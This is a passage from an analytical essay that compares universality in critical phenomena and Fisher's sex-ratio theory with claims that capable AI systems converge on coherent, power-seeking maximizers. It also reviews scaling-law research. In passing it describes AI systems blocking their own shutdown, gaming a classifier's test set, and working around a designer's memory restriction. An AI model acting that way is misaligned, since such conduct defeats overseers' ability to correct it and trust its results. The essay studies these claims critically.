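Batterman's later defense relies less on the three questions. He argues that universality is a kind of stability, and that the stability is what needs explaining. Following Kadanoff, he imagines a dial λ that gradually turns one system into another. At λ = 0, the arrows in an Ising model influence only their nearest neighbors. As λ increases, their second neighbors also count, and at λ = 1 they count as much as the nearest ones. Let m_λ be the magnetization at a given setting, as a function of the magnetic field h and the distance t from the critical temperature. Universality means that near the critical point

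m_λ(h, t) = k₁ × m_0(k₂ × h, k₃ × t)

The three constants depend on λ, and the critical temperature from which t is measured may shift too. So turning the dial stretches or shrinks the curve without changing its form, and the critical exponents stay the same. But if the dial lets a uniaxial magnet's arrows point in any direction, turning it moves the magnet into a different class.

Batterman then says that an explanation of universality has to show why the behavior is stable when the microscopic details change, and why the classes depend on dimension and symmetry. Citing dimension and symmetry as features that fluids and magnets share can't do this, because the explanation has to show why these features matter and the others don't.

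This is a better argument than the demand to explain why the features are common. If every fluid tested has three dimensions, a one-component order parameter and the same exponent, that observation alone gives little reason to expect the same exponent in the next fluid. A demonstration of stability covers untested fluids too. Still, a defender of common features could add the demonstration to the account and require an explanation to show that the shared features are sufficient for the behavior. The two sides would then disagree about little that matters to a physicist.

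Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, think that talk of irrelevance emphasizes the wrong thing. Before the renormalization group, the theories descended from van der Waals predicted too much universality. They gave an exponent of 1/2 for every material in any number of dimensions, when the exponents actually change with the number of dimensions. On Saatsi and Reutlinger's view, the renormalization group explains by showing how the exponents depend on dimension, symmetry and the range of the forces, and therefore how they would differ if these were different. The case of iron fluoride supports them. Knowing only that most chemical details are irrelevant would give a physicist no reason to expect the random zinc to alter the exponent, but the physicist could work this out from how temperature differences grow under averaging.

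Povich has a different complaint, that the renormalization group shows that the details are irrelevant but not why. He compares this to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex. Consciousness doesn't seem to depend on it, but knowing that doesn't tell us why. The distinction is sound, but the complaint doesn't apply to every calculation. In the central limit theorem, anyone who follows the adding and rescaling can see why lopsidedness disappears, and Povich concedes that the distinction is blurry for the lattice gas. His complaint is stronger where experiments have shown that something makes no difference and no calculation explains why.

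Many philosophers also assume that an explanation that ignores so many causes can't be causal. Sullivan disputes this in *Universality Caused*. Arithmetic, rather than any cause, explains why a father can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. Physicists also use mathematics to predict where a billiard ball will go, but there the mathematics describes causes. Sullivan argues that nobody has given a good reason to treat renormalization group explanations as noncausal, like the strawberry example. If she is right, Batterman and Rice's examples don't by themselves refute the view that models explain by isolating causes.

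Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, asks whether the calculations apply to real materials. Physicists carry out Kadanoff's block procedure on one representative model for each class, rather than averaging the actual forces between, for example, carbon dioxide molecules. According to Franklin, the procedure gives the exponents of the Ising model, and physicists only assume that carbon dioxide shares them. He prefers the field-theoretic version, which starts from a general equation for the order parameter that can represent many materials at once.

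Batterman turns this criticism around. The general equation already leaves out what distinguishes one material from another, and its form has the symmetry built in. So in his view the field-theoretic version assumes universality, and block averaging justifies using it. Both criticisms seem fair. Franklin admits that the approach he favors has technical gaps, because physicists can't in practice write down the equations containing the details that are supposed to drop out. For a real fluid, the case that these details are irrelevant combines calculations on simple models with general arguments for extending them, and it would be much weaker without the measured exponents.

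### Fisher's sex ratio

Batterman and Rice's other example comes from biology. In many species about half the offspring are male, although the species differ enormously in how they live and mate. Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. Every animal has one father and one mother. If males are rarer than females, the average male therefore has more offspring than the average female, and parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons will have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer rare. The reverse happens when females are rarer.

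Sons and daughters may need different amounts of food and care, so the argument has to include costs. Let M be the number of sons in the population, F the number of daughters, and G the number of offspring they have between them. An average son has G/M offspring and an average daughter has G/F. If a son costs C_M and a daughter costs C_F, parents get G/(M × C_M) grandchildren for each unit they spend on sons and G/(F × C_F) for each unit they spend on daughters. Selection stops favoring either sex when the two are equal:

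M × C_M = F × C_F

male share = M / (M + F) = C_F / (C_M + C_F)

With equal costs, half the offspring are male. If a son costs twice as much as a daughter, the male share is 1/(2 + 1), or one third. Among 300 offspring there would be 100 sons at two units each and 200 daughters at one unit each, so parents would spend 200 units on either sex. (Povich prints the formula with C_M on top, which gives the share of females.)

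These species all divide parental resources equally between sons and daughters. The sex ratio varies with the resources needed to raise each sex, much as the critical temperature varies between fluids that share an exponent.

Batterman and Rice identify the shared feature of populations with a one-to-one sex ratio as a "linear substitution cost", which Povich explains as sons and daughters requiring the same resources on average. Taken literally, linearity means that a parent who has one fewer son can always raise the same number of extra daughters, however many sons the parent started with. The sex ratio is one-to-one when having one fewer son allows exactly one extra daughter.

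Fisher's argument does prove that some details are irrelevant. In elephant seals, a few males father most of the pups and many father none, but this gives parents no reason to have fewer sons. If one male in ten fathers all the young, he has ten times as many as he would if all ten shared equally, so the average is still G/M. The argument doesn't depend on how evenly the males share the matings, or on litter size and diet, except where these change the costs.

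Povich remarks that Batterman and Rice don't name the mathematical method that would replace the renormalization group in biology. Natural selection doesn't fill that role, although it moves populations with different starting ratios to the same equilibrium, somewhat as averaging moves different systems to the same fixed point. Selection changes a population's sex ratio while the rules of mating and inheritance stay the same, so the shared equilibrium shows only that the starting ratio doesn't matter. The renormalization group is used to compare systems that follow different rules and determine which differences between the rules matter. For sex ratios, a biologist has to make a separate argument about each rule.

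Fisher's argument does depend on one of the rules, that a son competes for mates with males from the whole population. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton considered small parasites whose young mate where they hatch, before the females fly off. If only a few mothers have laid eggs in one place, brothers compete mostly with each other, so extra sons add few grandchildren.

In a simple example, two mothers share a site and have 100 offspring each. A mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons fertilize. If both have 50 sons, each mother scores 50 + 50 = 100. If one of them instead has an inherited tendency to have 25 sons and 75 daughters, her sons are a third of the 75 males present, so they fertilize about 42 of the 125 females, and she scores about 117. Mothers at other sites score 100, so the tendency spreads. Once every mother has 25 sons,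 each scores 150. A mother who then had 20 or 30 sons would score only about 149.

For n founding mothers, the stable male share is

(n − 1) / (2n)

This gives 0.25 for two mothers, 0.4 for five and 0.45 for ten. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. The formula assumes ordinary inheritance from two parents, and inbreeding changes the numbers somewhat in wasps, whose males hatch from unfertilized eggs.

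In all these cases a son takes as many resources to raise as a daughter, yet the sex ratio isn't one-to-one and parents don't divide their resources equally between sons and daughters. So equal resources per child are not enough to put a population in Fisher's class, because population structure can move it out. The ratio departs from one half by 1/(2n), where n is the number of mothers at each site, so a population with many mothers at each site behaves as Fisher described. The lopsidedness of a distribution disappears as one adds up more draws, but a species in which two mothers share each site keeps its ratio of one quarter for as long as it lives that way.

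Hamilton also considered genes on the Y chromosome. These pass only from father to son, so they gain from a bias towards sons even when males are already common. Fisher's argument excludes them by assuming that the genes controlling the sex ratio pass equally through both sexes.

Morita, in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, distinguishes simplicity that is assumed from simplicity that is derived. The ideal gas law applies approximately to many different gases, but physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and exert no forces at a distance, so the law is simple because its assumptions are. For critical phenomena, physicists start with complicated interactions and use the renormalization group to show which of them matter, which gives a simple result. Fisher's model mostly presupposes its simplicity. It assumes mating across the whole population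 and equal transmission of genes, and Hamilton found that the result changes without these assumptions. The uneven sharing of matings is an exception, because Fisher's reasoning allows for it and shows that it cancels.

### Claims of universality beyond critical points

Critics often say that Batterman and Rice's account works only where physicists can use the renormalization group. Rice (2022), in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, rejects this restriction and applies the account to living and other self-propelled systems, including flocks of birds, schools of fish and colonies of bacteria. These systems have very different parts. Birds flap their wings, while many bacteria rotate tiny filaments. Rice argues that no common cause or mechanism could explain why they move together in similar ways.

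His main example is a model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Points move across a plane at a constant speed. At each step, every point turns to the average direction of the points within a fixed radius, plus a random error. When the points are dense and the errors are small, they all end up moving in the same direction. With larger errors, they move more or less at random. The average velocity of all the points is an order parameter, close to zero in the disordered state and close to its maximum when the points move together.

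Vicsek and colleagues found the same behavior over a hundredfold range of speeds, from 0.003 to 0.3 in the model's units. They also fitted power laws to the onset of collective motion, with an exponent of 0.45 ± 0.07 when they varied the random error and 0.35 ± 0.06 when they varied the density. Rice cites later work by Vicsek and Anna Zafeiris, who argue that it doesn't matter where the individuals get their energy or how they keep to similar speeds. On this basis, he concludes that the model and many real groups belong to the same universality class.

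The simulations show that the model's behavior is stable when its speed changes, which demonstrates, to a limited extent, that speed is an irrelevant detail. They don't show that starlings or bacteria are in the same class as the model. A measured exponent that agreed closely with the model's would help, but errors of about 15% are too large to rule out many other classes. The exponents may not even describe a true critical point. Hugues Chaté and colleagues, among others, later ran simulations with many more points and found that collective motion begins with an abrupt jump, which smaller simulations had smoothed out. That would remove the reason for comparing flocks with magnets near their critical temperature, although the groups might still be alike in other ways.

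Rice is probably right that wings and bacterial filaments share no mechanism that would explain the pattern. But in the model every individual tends to move the way its neighbors do, and the model applies only to real groups that do something similar. Biologists can check for this shared feature, which is comparable to the locality, conservation and symmetry that fluids share. A universality claim needs an argument that each difference it sets aside doesn't affect the pattern. That argument doesn't have to use the renormalization group, since Fisher showed without it that uneven mating cancels out. For flocks, much of the argument is still missing.

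## What would have to correspond in AI systems

The explanation for fluids and magnets has several parts, and anyone who claims that capable AI systems form a universality class has to name a counterpart for each. These are the most natural choices:

| Part | Fluids and magnets | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Space of systems | All possible sets of couplings | All possible policies |
| Averaging step | Merge blocks of sites and rescale lengths | No agreed counterpart |
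| Fixed point | A system that looks the same at every magnification | An expected-utility maximizer |
| Irrelevant details | Shapes of molecules, type of lattice | Architecture, random starting weights |
| Details that matter | Temperature and field; dimension and symmetry | Perhaps the training objective and how far ahead it rewards planning |
| Shared behavior | Critical exponents | Coherence and power-seeking, on a stated measure |

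A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action a system could take, given everything it has observed so far. Policies are easier to compare than weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, because two architectures usually have different numbers of weights and no way to pair them up. But two architectures can implement exactly the same policy, so architecture is not a coordinate of the space of policies in the way that a coupling is a coordinate of the space of physical models. Calling architecture "irrelevant" therefore has to mean that the differences in behavior it causes shrink under the averaging step.

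The candidate minimal model is the expected-utility maximizer. There is a different maximizer for every utility function, whereas the critical fixed point of the Ising model is a single system. The central limit theorem also leads to a family of normal distributions, but they differ only in width, so a change of units turns any of them into any other. No change of units turns a program that maximizes parcel deliveries into one that maximizes the cleanliness of the vans. Showing that capable systems approach some maximizer would therefore establish at most that each is coherent, meaning that one utility function can rank its options the way it does. Extending the result to power-seeking also requires showing that maximizers with different utility functions seek power alike, and theorems about power-seeking are attempts to show this.

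The shared behavior is harder to define than a critical exponent. A researcher can measure how often an AI system blocks its own shutdown, but that rate depends on the test as well as the system. A closer counterpart to an exponent would be a pattern that holds across different tests, such as how the rate changes as systems become more capable.

### Describing behavior more coarsely

The most literal counterpart of averaging is to describe what a system does in less and less detail. Suppose two programs deliver the same parcels in the same city. One plans the whole day's route each morning, and the other picks a new stop after every delivery. Their second-by-second logs look different, their lists of districts served by noon differ less, and their daily lists of parcels delivered on time might be identical. If differences between programs regularly disappeared as the logs got coarser, and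 each coarser log contained enough information to predict the next, this would be a real counterpart of Kadanoff's blocks.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues propose using renormalization to understand the insides of neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), but they acknowledge that parts of the method are missing. Kadanoff's blocks consist of neighboring arrows, but in a network "neighboring" could mean adjacent words in a text, related items in the data or similar internal representations. The quantities in a network also have no units, and they say the principle for rescaling them after averaging is still unknown.

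Researchers haven't settled on a scale either. *Renormalization Redux*, an essay on applying field theory to AI, lists at least three candidates: a network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of its data. Greenspan and colleagues rule out width and dataset size, which they regard as control parameters, settings that put a network into one broad regime or another. They expect researchers to discover the right scale in trained networks. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in stages. Heavy noise leaves only the overall composition visible, and textures and edges emerge as the noise decreases, so the noise level acts as a scale. But this scale applies to images and doesn't provide a way to average an agent's choices.

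Averaging can also go too far. Greenspan and colleagues expect that averaging a network indefinitely would leave only meaningless noise, so they stop at the scale where someone measures the behavior of interest. Similarly, the description "some vans moved" fits every delivery program, including terrible ones, so agreement at that level is worthless. Anyone claiming universality has to name the behavior beforehand and show that the coarse description preserves it while other differences disappear.

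Physicists can already do calculations of this type for simple networks. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola and Helias, 2025) studies networks that are only slightly nonlinear and learn from data with power-law statistics. It classifies small changes to the network as relevant or irrelevant, and finds a form of universality when the amount of data is large. But the behavior it studies is the learning curve, which shows how a network's error falls as it receives more training examples. Two networks with identical learning curves could still act quite differently when someone tries to switch them off.

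Greenspan and colleagues ask whether a few relevant directions could support statements about "whole classes of AI behavior", but warn that there is no fundamental reason for the space of networks to have the necessary fixed points. Coarser description is therefore the right kind of step, but it is still only a proposal for coherence and power-seeking.

### Steps that change the systems themselves

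Most arguments that capable AI systems will become alike concern training, competition or self-modification, all of which change the systems. Universality arguments in physics are different because averaging changes only the description of a system. When a physicist groups the molecules in the vessel into blocks, the carbon dioxide itself does not change.

The calculation of the exponent β required both descriptions to give the same energy for the same magnet. A network before training and the same network afterwards are in effect two different systems, and nothing requires them to agree on any quantity, so training can't yield an exponent in the same way. Training might still cause convergence, where systems that began differently end up alike.

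**Training and scale.** *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* argues that sufficiently varied training produces systems that search for good actions instead of following fixed rules. It relies on a toy model from an earlier paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend on N tasks. It can tune separate rules for each task, or it can build a search procedure that works out what to do when a task arrives. If a search procedure of strength x costs f(x) to build, each task receives

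(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of search requires 20. With ten tasks, putting everything into rules gives each task 100 units, while putting everything into search gives it 50. With 1,000 tasks, rules give each task only one unit, while search still gives it 50. The essay concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be an optimizer that runs its own searches.

The toy model exaggerates the advantage of search by assuming that every task needs completely different rules. More importantly, a program can search within each task without having one set of preferences across tasks. For example, it could search thoroughly for the quickest route on every trip and have no preferences about what happens between trips.

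Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe how far a trained model falls short of the best possible solution to its objective. The shortfall is the sum of three errors:

- Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function.
- Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet.
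- Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best available weights.

Larger networks, more data and more computing power can reduce these three errors, which vanish only in an infinite limit. This somewhat resembles the way irrelevant details shrink under averaging. But the limit is the best solution to the training objective. For a network trained to predict the next word, the limit is a perfect predictor, which need not prefer any state of the world to another. With finite data, many functions also fit the training examples but disagree elsewhere. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to associate foliage with insects and could fail to recognize an insect on an unusual background. Scale may make systems that share an objective more alike, at least in situations that resemble their training, but it doesn't make the objective irrelevant.

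Capability may correspond better to a fluid's closeness to its critical temperature than to the averaging itself. When an experimenter brings a fluid closer to that temperature, it takes more averaging steps for the system to leave the fixed point. Greater capability could similarly make the shared behavior easier to see, which would explain why the claim is only about *sufficiently* capable systems. Researchers would still need to find the averaging step in AI systems.

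**Competition.** Selection can happen outside biology. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the examples of a researcher who discards some designs and keeps others, and of traders who go bankrupt if they trade badly. If inconsistent systems lose to consistent ones, the survivors should look more like the ideal agent. However, *Selection Theorems* points out that many of the relevant theorems aren't directly about selection. They prove that some other strategy does better, and the reader has to assume that the better strategy will win. It may not win if no competitor uses it or if it takes too many resources to run. Companies that buy delivery software compare price and punctuality, so they are unlikely to replace a program because it has circular preferences among three similar routes.

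Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more ambitious argument in the discussion of the essay *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (A VNM-agent, named for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, maximizes expected utility.) He thinks that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete agents that also care about other things. He calls this self-evident because "outcompete" can mean having more effect on the distant future. That definition makes the claim nearly automatic, but it doesn't imply that such agents will become more common. The essay's author replies that an agent devoted to one branch of mathematics might do best by filling the world with researchers who, unlike itself, love mathematics in general, since they would need less supervision.

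**Self-modification.** An AI system that can rewrite its own code might remove its inconsistencies. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ability to self-modify does no harm to a perfect maximizer. Such an agent evaluates every possible change by its current utility function, so it has no reason to adopt a different one. In that sense, it is a fixed point of self-modification. For AI systems to form a universality class, imperfect agents would also have to move towards that fixed point.

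Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out what can happen to imperfect agents in the worst case. Their agents receive between 0 and 1 unit of value at each time step and discount the future, so that each step of delay multiplies a value by γ, a number below 1. If an agent's decisions can fall short of the best by up to ε, then the loss it may suffer at step t is

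ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). A loss that lies t − 1 steps ahead counts for only γ^(t − 1) of its full size in the agent's present calculation. A rewrite that does great damage later can therefore look like an error of no more than ε now.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached the maximum of 10, so the agent may have lost everything it could have gained. By contrast, if the agent always makes the best decision but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01, the possible loss stays at 0.2 however many times the agent rewrites itself. Tětek and colleagues found the same for wrong beliefs about the world and for the wrong discount factor.

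In renormalization terms, errors in decision-making behave like a relevant detail and the other flaws like marginal ones. None of them shrinks, so nothing in this model moves imperfect agents closer to the ideal. These results describe worst cases, and the model assumes that agents can rewrite themselves without limit and that no human corrects them. A typical agent might do much better, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

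Convergence through any of these processes could justify using the ideal agent as a model, but it would be more fragile than universality in physics. It would apply only to systems that had been through enough of the process, and people can interrupt it. A developer can stop training early or prevent a model from changing its own code, whereas no experimenter can stop molecular detail from averaging out near a critical point. Showing that architecture is irrelevant would also require varying the architecture and still finding the same result. Repeating one training run from different random weights tests only whether the starting point matters, like varying the starting sex ratio in Fisher's model.

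### The convergent rationality thesis

The machine learning researcher David Krueger made the closest earlier statement of the claim in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019). He asks whether AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent, where "rational" means roughly that they choose actions for their consequences. He calls this idea the convergent rationality thesis, though he admits that he hasn't formulated it well enough to deserve the name.

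Krueger's example is a program that learns to classify images as accurately as possible. Suppose it sorts photographs of cats and dogs, and some are so blurred that even the best guess is sometimes wrong. Better guessing can't bring it to 100% accuracy, but if it could replace all the test photographs with photographs of cats, it could get there by answering "cat" every time. In his experience, ordinary training doesn't produce programs that do this, even when they have the opportunity. Under a strong version of the thesis, they would start to do it given enough capacity and "optimization pressure".

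Krueger suspects that this is wrong. From an engineer's point of view, rationality looks like a design choice, because a developer can build a system that ignores the future or give it a permanently flawed model of the world. He compares self-improvement to counting. Adding 1 repeatedly never reaches infinity, and a self-improving agent may likewise face limits it can't cross, so it would have to start on the other side. Donald Hobson, a commenter, suggests that self-improvement would remove some flaws and preserve others. He thinks an agent that cares only about the next hour would build a successor that cares only about the first hour of its own existence.

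Even so, a designer's restriction may not hold. Another commenter cites OpenAI's report on simulated robots whose controller had no internal memory. The developers believed the robots sometimes stored information in the position of their arms. Krueger also thinks that random changes combined with evolutionary pressure might push systems past limits that deliberate self-improvement would never cross.

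Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies that advanced systems will probably pursue goals because people will design them to. People want things done, and he argues that goal-directed systems are the only kind they know how to build that would do them. He sees nothing preventing people from building other kinds too, such as Google Maps. Byrnes similarly argues that the best way to achieve something like curing Alzheimer's disease is generally to build an agent that optimizes for it. He adds that some developers would build such agents by accident, and that it would be hard to get everyone on Earth to refrain forever.

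This is a different argument, with different predictions. If Shah and Byrnes are right, AI systems will resemble each other because their designers wanted similar things, much as cars all have brakes. Designers who wanted something else could build it. On Krueger's thesis, the systems would resemble each other whether or not anyone wanted them to. He accepts that people's incentives are the larger source of risk, but he insists on keeping the two arguments separate. He is right to separate them when the question is universality, because only his thesis makes the designers' intentions an irrelevant detail. Shah does allow one exception, that training might produce a goal-directed process inside a system that nobody designed to have one.

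Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, thinks that decisions about safety don't have to wait until the thesis is settled. He argues that most of its practical consequences follow if it has even a 1% chance of being true, and that any plan that assumes it is false needs strong arguments for that assumption. He adds that even if capable systems don't become agents by themselves, someone could use them to build one. This is sensible advice about risk, but it isn't evidence for the thesis, and a researcher could follow it while still thinking that capable systems probably don't form a class.

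### Measuring capability separately

Shah also asked what "capable" and "rational" could mean in the thesis if they have nothing to do with what people want from AI. As his question suggests, the thesis would be empty if a system counted as a capable optimizer only when it consistently pursued one set of preferences and overcame whatever got in its way. Every capable optimizer would then be coherent, and probably power-seeking as well, and no experiment could show otherwise. This would be like defining a fluid as a substance with an exponent of 0.326 and then concluding that all fluids have the same exponent.

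Defining capability only by success at tasks avoids this problem, and two recent theorems show that claims using such a definition can be substantive. Both measure capability by regret, which is how far an agent's results fall short of the best possible. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent with low enough regret across many different goals, including goals with several stages, must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The model must be more accurate if the regret is lower or the goals have more stages. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires low regret only on average, over families of prediction tasks, and proves that the agent's memory must then distinguish between situations that call for different predictions.

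Both theorems derive an agent's internal structure from its performance, rather than defining a capable agent as one with a world model, and the results don't depend on whether the agent is a transformer or a recurrent network. A proof that capable systems are coherent or power-seeking would need to work in much the same way. But these theorems concern what an agent knows, and an agent with an excellent model of the world can still use it inconsistently. For example, the van program could predict every traffic jam in the city and still have circular preferences among its three routes.

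The choice of tasks can bring some of the circularity back. If every task is a months-long project, a system may have to pursue one aim consistently to score well, so finding coherence within those projects would be unsurprising. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring capability on one set of tasks and coherence on choices that don't affect the score.

Coherence can become empty too, if nothing could fail the test for it. Krueger notes that even strict rule-following can count as maximizing some contrived utility function. The van program's circular preferences would pass if its utility function could assign a separate value to every possible history of choices, and would fail only if the function had to rank the three routes themselves. A useful measure of coherence therefore has to restrict what utility functions can depend on, so that a capable system could fail it.

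### Three claims of different strength

The strongest claim is that all capable optimizers form one class, whatever their architecture, data or training objective. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* comes close to this in its discussion of any sufficiently powerful AI. One well-established exception would refute the claim. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* gives the example of chess programs, which far surpass humans but consider only legal moves and never try to hack their way out of a losing game. Chess programs are too narrow to count as capable here, but they show that strong optimization alone isn't enough to put a system in the class, so defenders of the claim have to explain why breadth would change the outcome. A system that could do most office work while considering only a fixed list of permitted actions would be a much more serious exception.

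A more modest claim is that capable systems form a class only if they meet stated conditions. One plausible condition is long-horizon training on outcomes, which scores a system on the result of a long series of actions instead of on each action separately. This claim is closer to physics, where membership of a class depends on conditions such as dimension and symmetry. It is also easier to test, because different architectures should behave alike when trained under the same conditions, and a single architecture should behave differently when the conditions change. But the claim becomes circular if researchers can check a condition only by looking at the behavior, as with "trained in a way that produces power-seeking".

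There may also be several classes, with the expected-utility maximizer representing only one. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* suggests that economies could be another. An economy has no fixed utility function, because money and influence keep moving between people who want different things. It can also violate the independence axiom, which requires that a choice between two options not change when the same chance of some third outcome is added to both. Imagine a village that must choose between a bridge and a school in any year without a flood. If a flood becomes possible, the villagers who fear it most spend their money on sandbags. They then have less influence over the choice in a dry year, so a flood that never happened can change which project the village picks. Yet economies get better at getting things done over time. The essay treats the example as tentative because its author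 knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself from thieves or invaders.

Byrnes gives a reason to expect more than one stable kind of agent. An agent that cares about being honest would rate a plan poorly if it made the agent stop caring, so its honesty could survive reflection as well as a goal about the future would. If there are several classes, systems should fall into distinct groups. A few details of a system's design and training should determine its group, and most other details should make no difference within that group. If behavior instead varies gradually with every detail, there are no universality classes.

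Telling these possibilities apart requires more than one kind of test. The same essay suggests that language models might be converging on something that resembles an expected-utility maximizer only locally, as a small patch of a sphere looks flat. A model could then choose between gambles for money much as a maximizer would, but respond completely differently when someone offers to change its goals.

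## Whether training erases differences between neural networks

Training could make different networks end up alike, even though it isn't an averaging step in the physicist's sense. Researchers have looked for this convergence in how networks' errors fall, how they represent their inputs, and what they learn about their surroundings. The most precise agreement so far is in how errors fall, which is the least informative of the three about coherence or power-seeking.

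### Loss curves that coincide

A network's loss is its average error on the training objective. A language model's loss is lower when it gives more probability to the word that comes next. Larger networks train for longer and finish with a lower loss, so their loss curves look different from those of smaller networks. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* that the curves nevertheless have the same shape.

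They rescaled both axes. The horizontal axis became x, the fraction of the training run completed. On the vertical axis, they subtracted L_0, an estimate of the loss that no amount of training or extra size would remove, and divided by the value at the end of the run:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L_0) / (L(1) − L_0)

Rescaling makes every curve end at 1, so only the agreement before the end is informative. When the learning rate (the size of the training adjustments) shrank to zero during the run, the curves agreed closely. For up to the last half of training, curves from networks of different sizes differed less than curves from repeated runs of a single network with different random starting weights. Batterman described this kind of agreement with his dial, where changing a detail stretches a curve without altering its shape.

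For a constant learning rate, the collapse follows from a formula that fits many loss curves. Let t be the amount of training data and p the number of weights. Leaving out constant multipliers,

L = L_0 + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

The computing power a run needs is proportional to t × p. For a fixed amount of it, the lowest loss occurs where μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). At the end of an optimal run, the two terms therefore have the same ratio r = ν/μ in every network, and substituting this gives

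ℓ(x) = (r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The number of weights cancels out. If μ and ν were both 1/3, for example, every network's removable loss one eighth of the way through training would be 1.5 times its final value.

The result depends on matching the length of training to the size of the network. Qiu and colleagues trained transformers to predict moves in chess games, increasing the amount of data in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power 1.02. When they changed that power to 1.2, the curves separated. Each schedule for reducing the learning rate also produced its own curve. The networks in each comparison had the same basic architecture and the same data, so the collapse shows that size is irrelevant under these conditions but doesn't show whether architecture is too.

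The transformers in that study had only 10 to 80 million weights. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing in language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights, a thousandfold range in computing power. The curves coincided only when the models matched in three settings: the amount of text per weight, the learning-rate schedule, and the share of the run over which the training algorithm in effect averages its past updates. The curves of Meta's Llama-2 models, which differ in these settings, don't coincide. Engineers can also use the shared curve to detect faults. In one run with 1.8 billion weights, a departure from it revealed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve turned upward.

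### What changes the exponent

A more ambitious claim is that the exponents themselves are the same for different architectures and data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models form a universality class in this sense, with the loss

L = c_τ / τ^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L_0

Here τ is training time (with each step weighted by its learning rate), m is the network's width, and ℓ is its depth. The coefficients c vary between models, just as the amplitude B varies between magnets, while the exponents 1/3, 1 and 1 stay fixed.

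The argument for the exponent 1/3 implies that it doesn't depend on some details of the data. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let s be the overall size of the scores. As s grows, the model becomes more confident, and its loss remains large only where the two best answers nearly tie. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². So s³ grows in proportion to time τ, and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Data with twice as many near-ties would give the loss a larger coefficient but the same exponent.

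The measurements agree only roughly. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four models from the open Pythia family, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, the original estimate of the exponent for data was 0.28, and a later reanalysis gave 0.37. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data would take about 12 times as much data with an exponent of 0.28, 6.5 times as much with 0.37, and 8 times as much with 1/3. The exponents for fluids and magnets agree much more closely. Liu and Gore describe their universality class as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

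Others think the exponents come from the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict them from how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next word. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched how two kinds of transformer learned from simple stories and from Wikipedia text. If they are right, the same architecture can fall into a different class when it is trained on data with different statistics. Liu and Gore put the predicted exponents at 0.14 to 0.19 and suggest that these apply early in training, before the model's predictions become sharply peaked. That would reconcile the two theories, but it is unclear exactly when one regime gives way to the other. In the nearly linear networks that Peraza Coppola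 and Helias analyzed, the exponent also depends on the data and the architecture together.

The training algorithm, or optimizer, is a harder case. Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, compared seven optimizers on a one-layer model. They split the loss into a part due to scores that are still too small and a part due to weights that point in the wrong direction. Under plain gradient descent on small batches of data, these parts fell with training time with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33. Under Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08. But when they chose the best learning rate for each amount of data, the loss fell with exponent 0.341 under both. The shared exponent appears only at the right learning rate, much as fluids share exponents only at the right temperature.

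Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, reached a different conclusion about the exponent for model size. They studied a network in which only the last layer is trained. On data with statistics roughly like those of language, the exponent was 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for a method that corrects for the unequal variance of different features. Doubling the network's size would reduce the loss by about 8% in the first case and 20% in the second. However, they stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps and solved directly for the other method's answer, so unfinished training may account for part of the gap. An optimizer with a larger exponent should also have an advantage that grows with model size. But Ramani and Jain cite measurements on language models in which the advantage of two newer optimizers shrank from a factor of about 1.4 to 1.1 as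 the models grew, and they leave open whether their result applies to such models.

Architecture can change a scaling law's exponent as well as its coefficients. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares networks that predict the forces between atoms. When a molecule rotates, the forces rotate with it. Some architectures build in this symmetry, while others have to learn it from examples. The exponents for model size, data and computing power all depended on the architecture, and architectures with built-in symmetry had better exponents. This would not surprise a physicist, because symmetry also separates magnets into universality classes.

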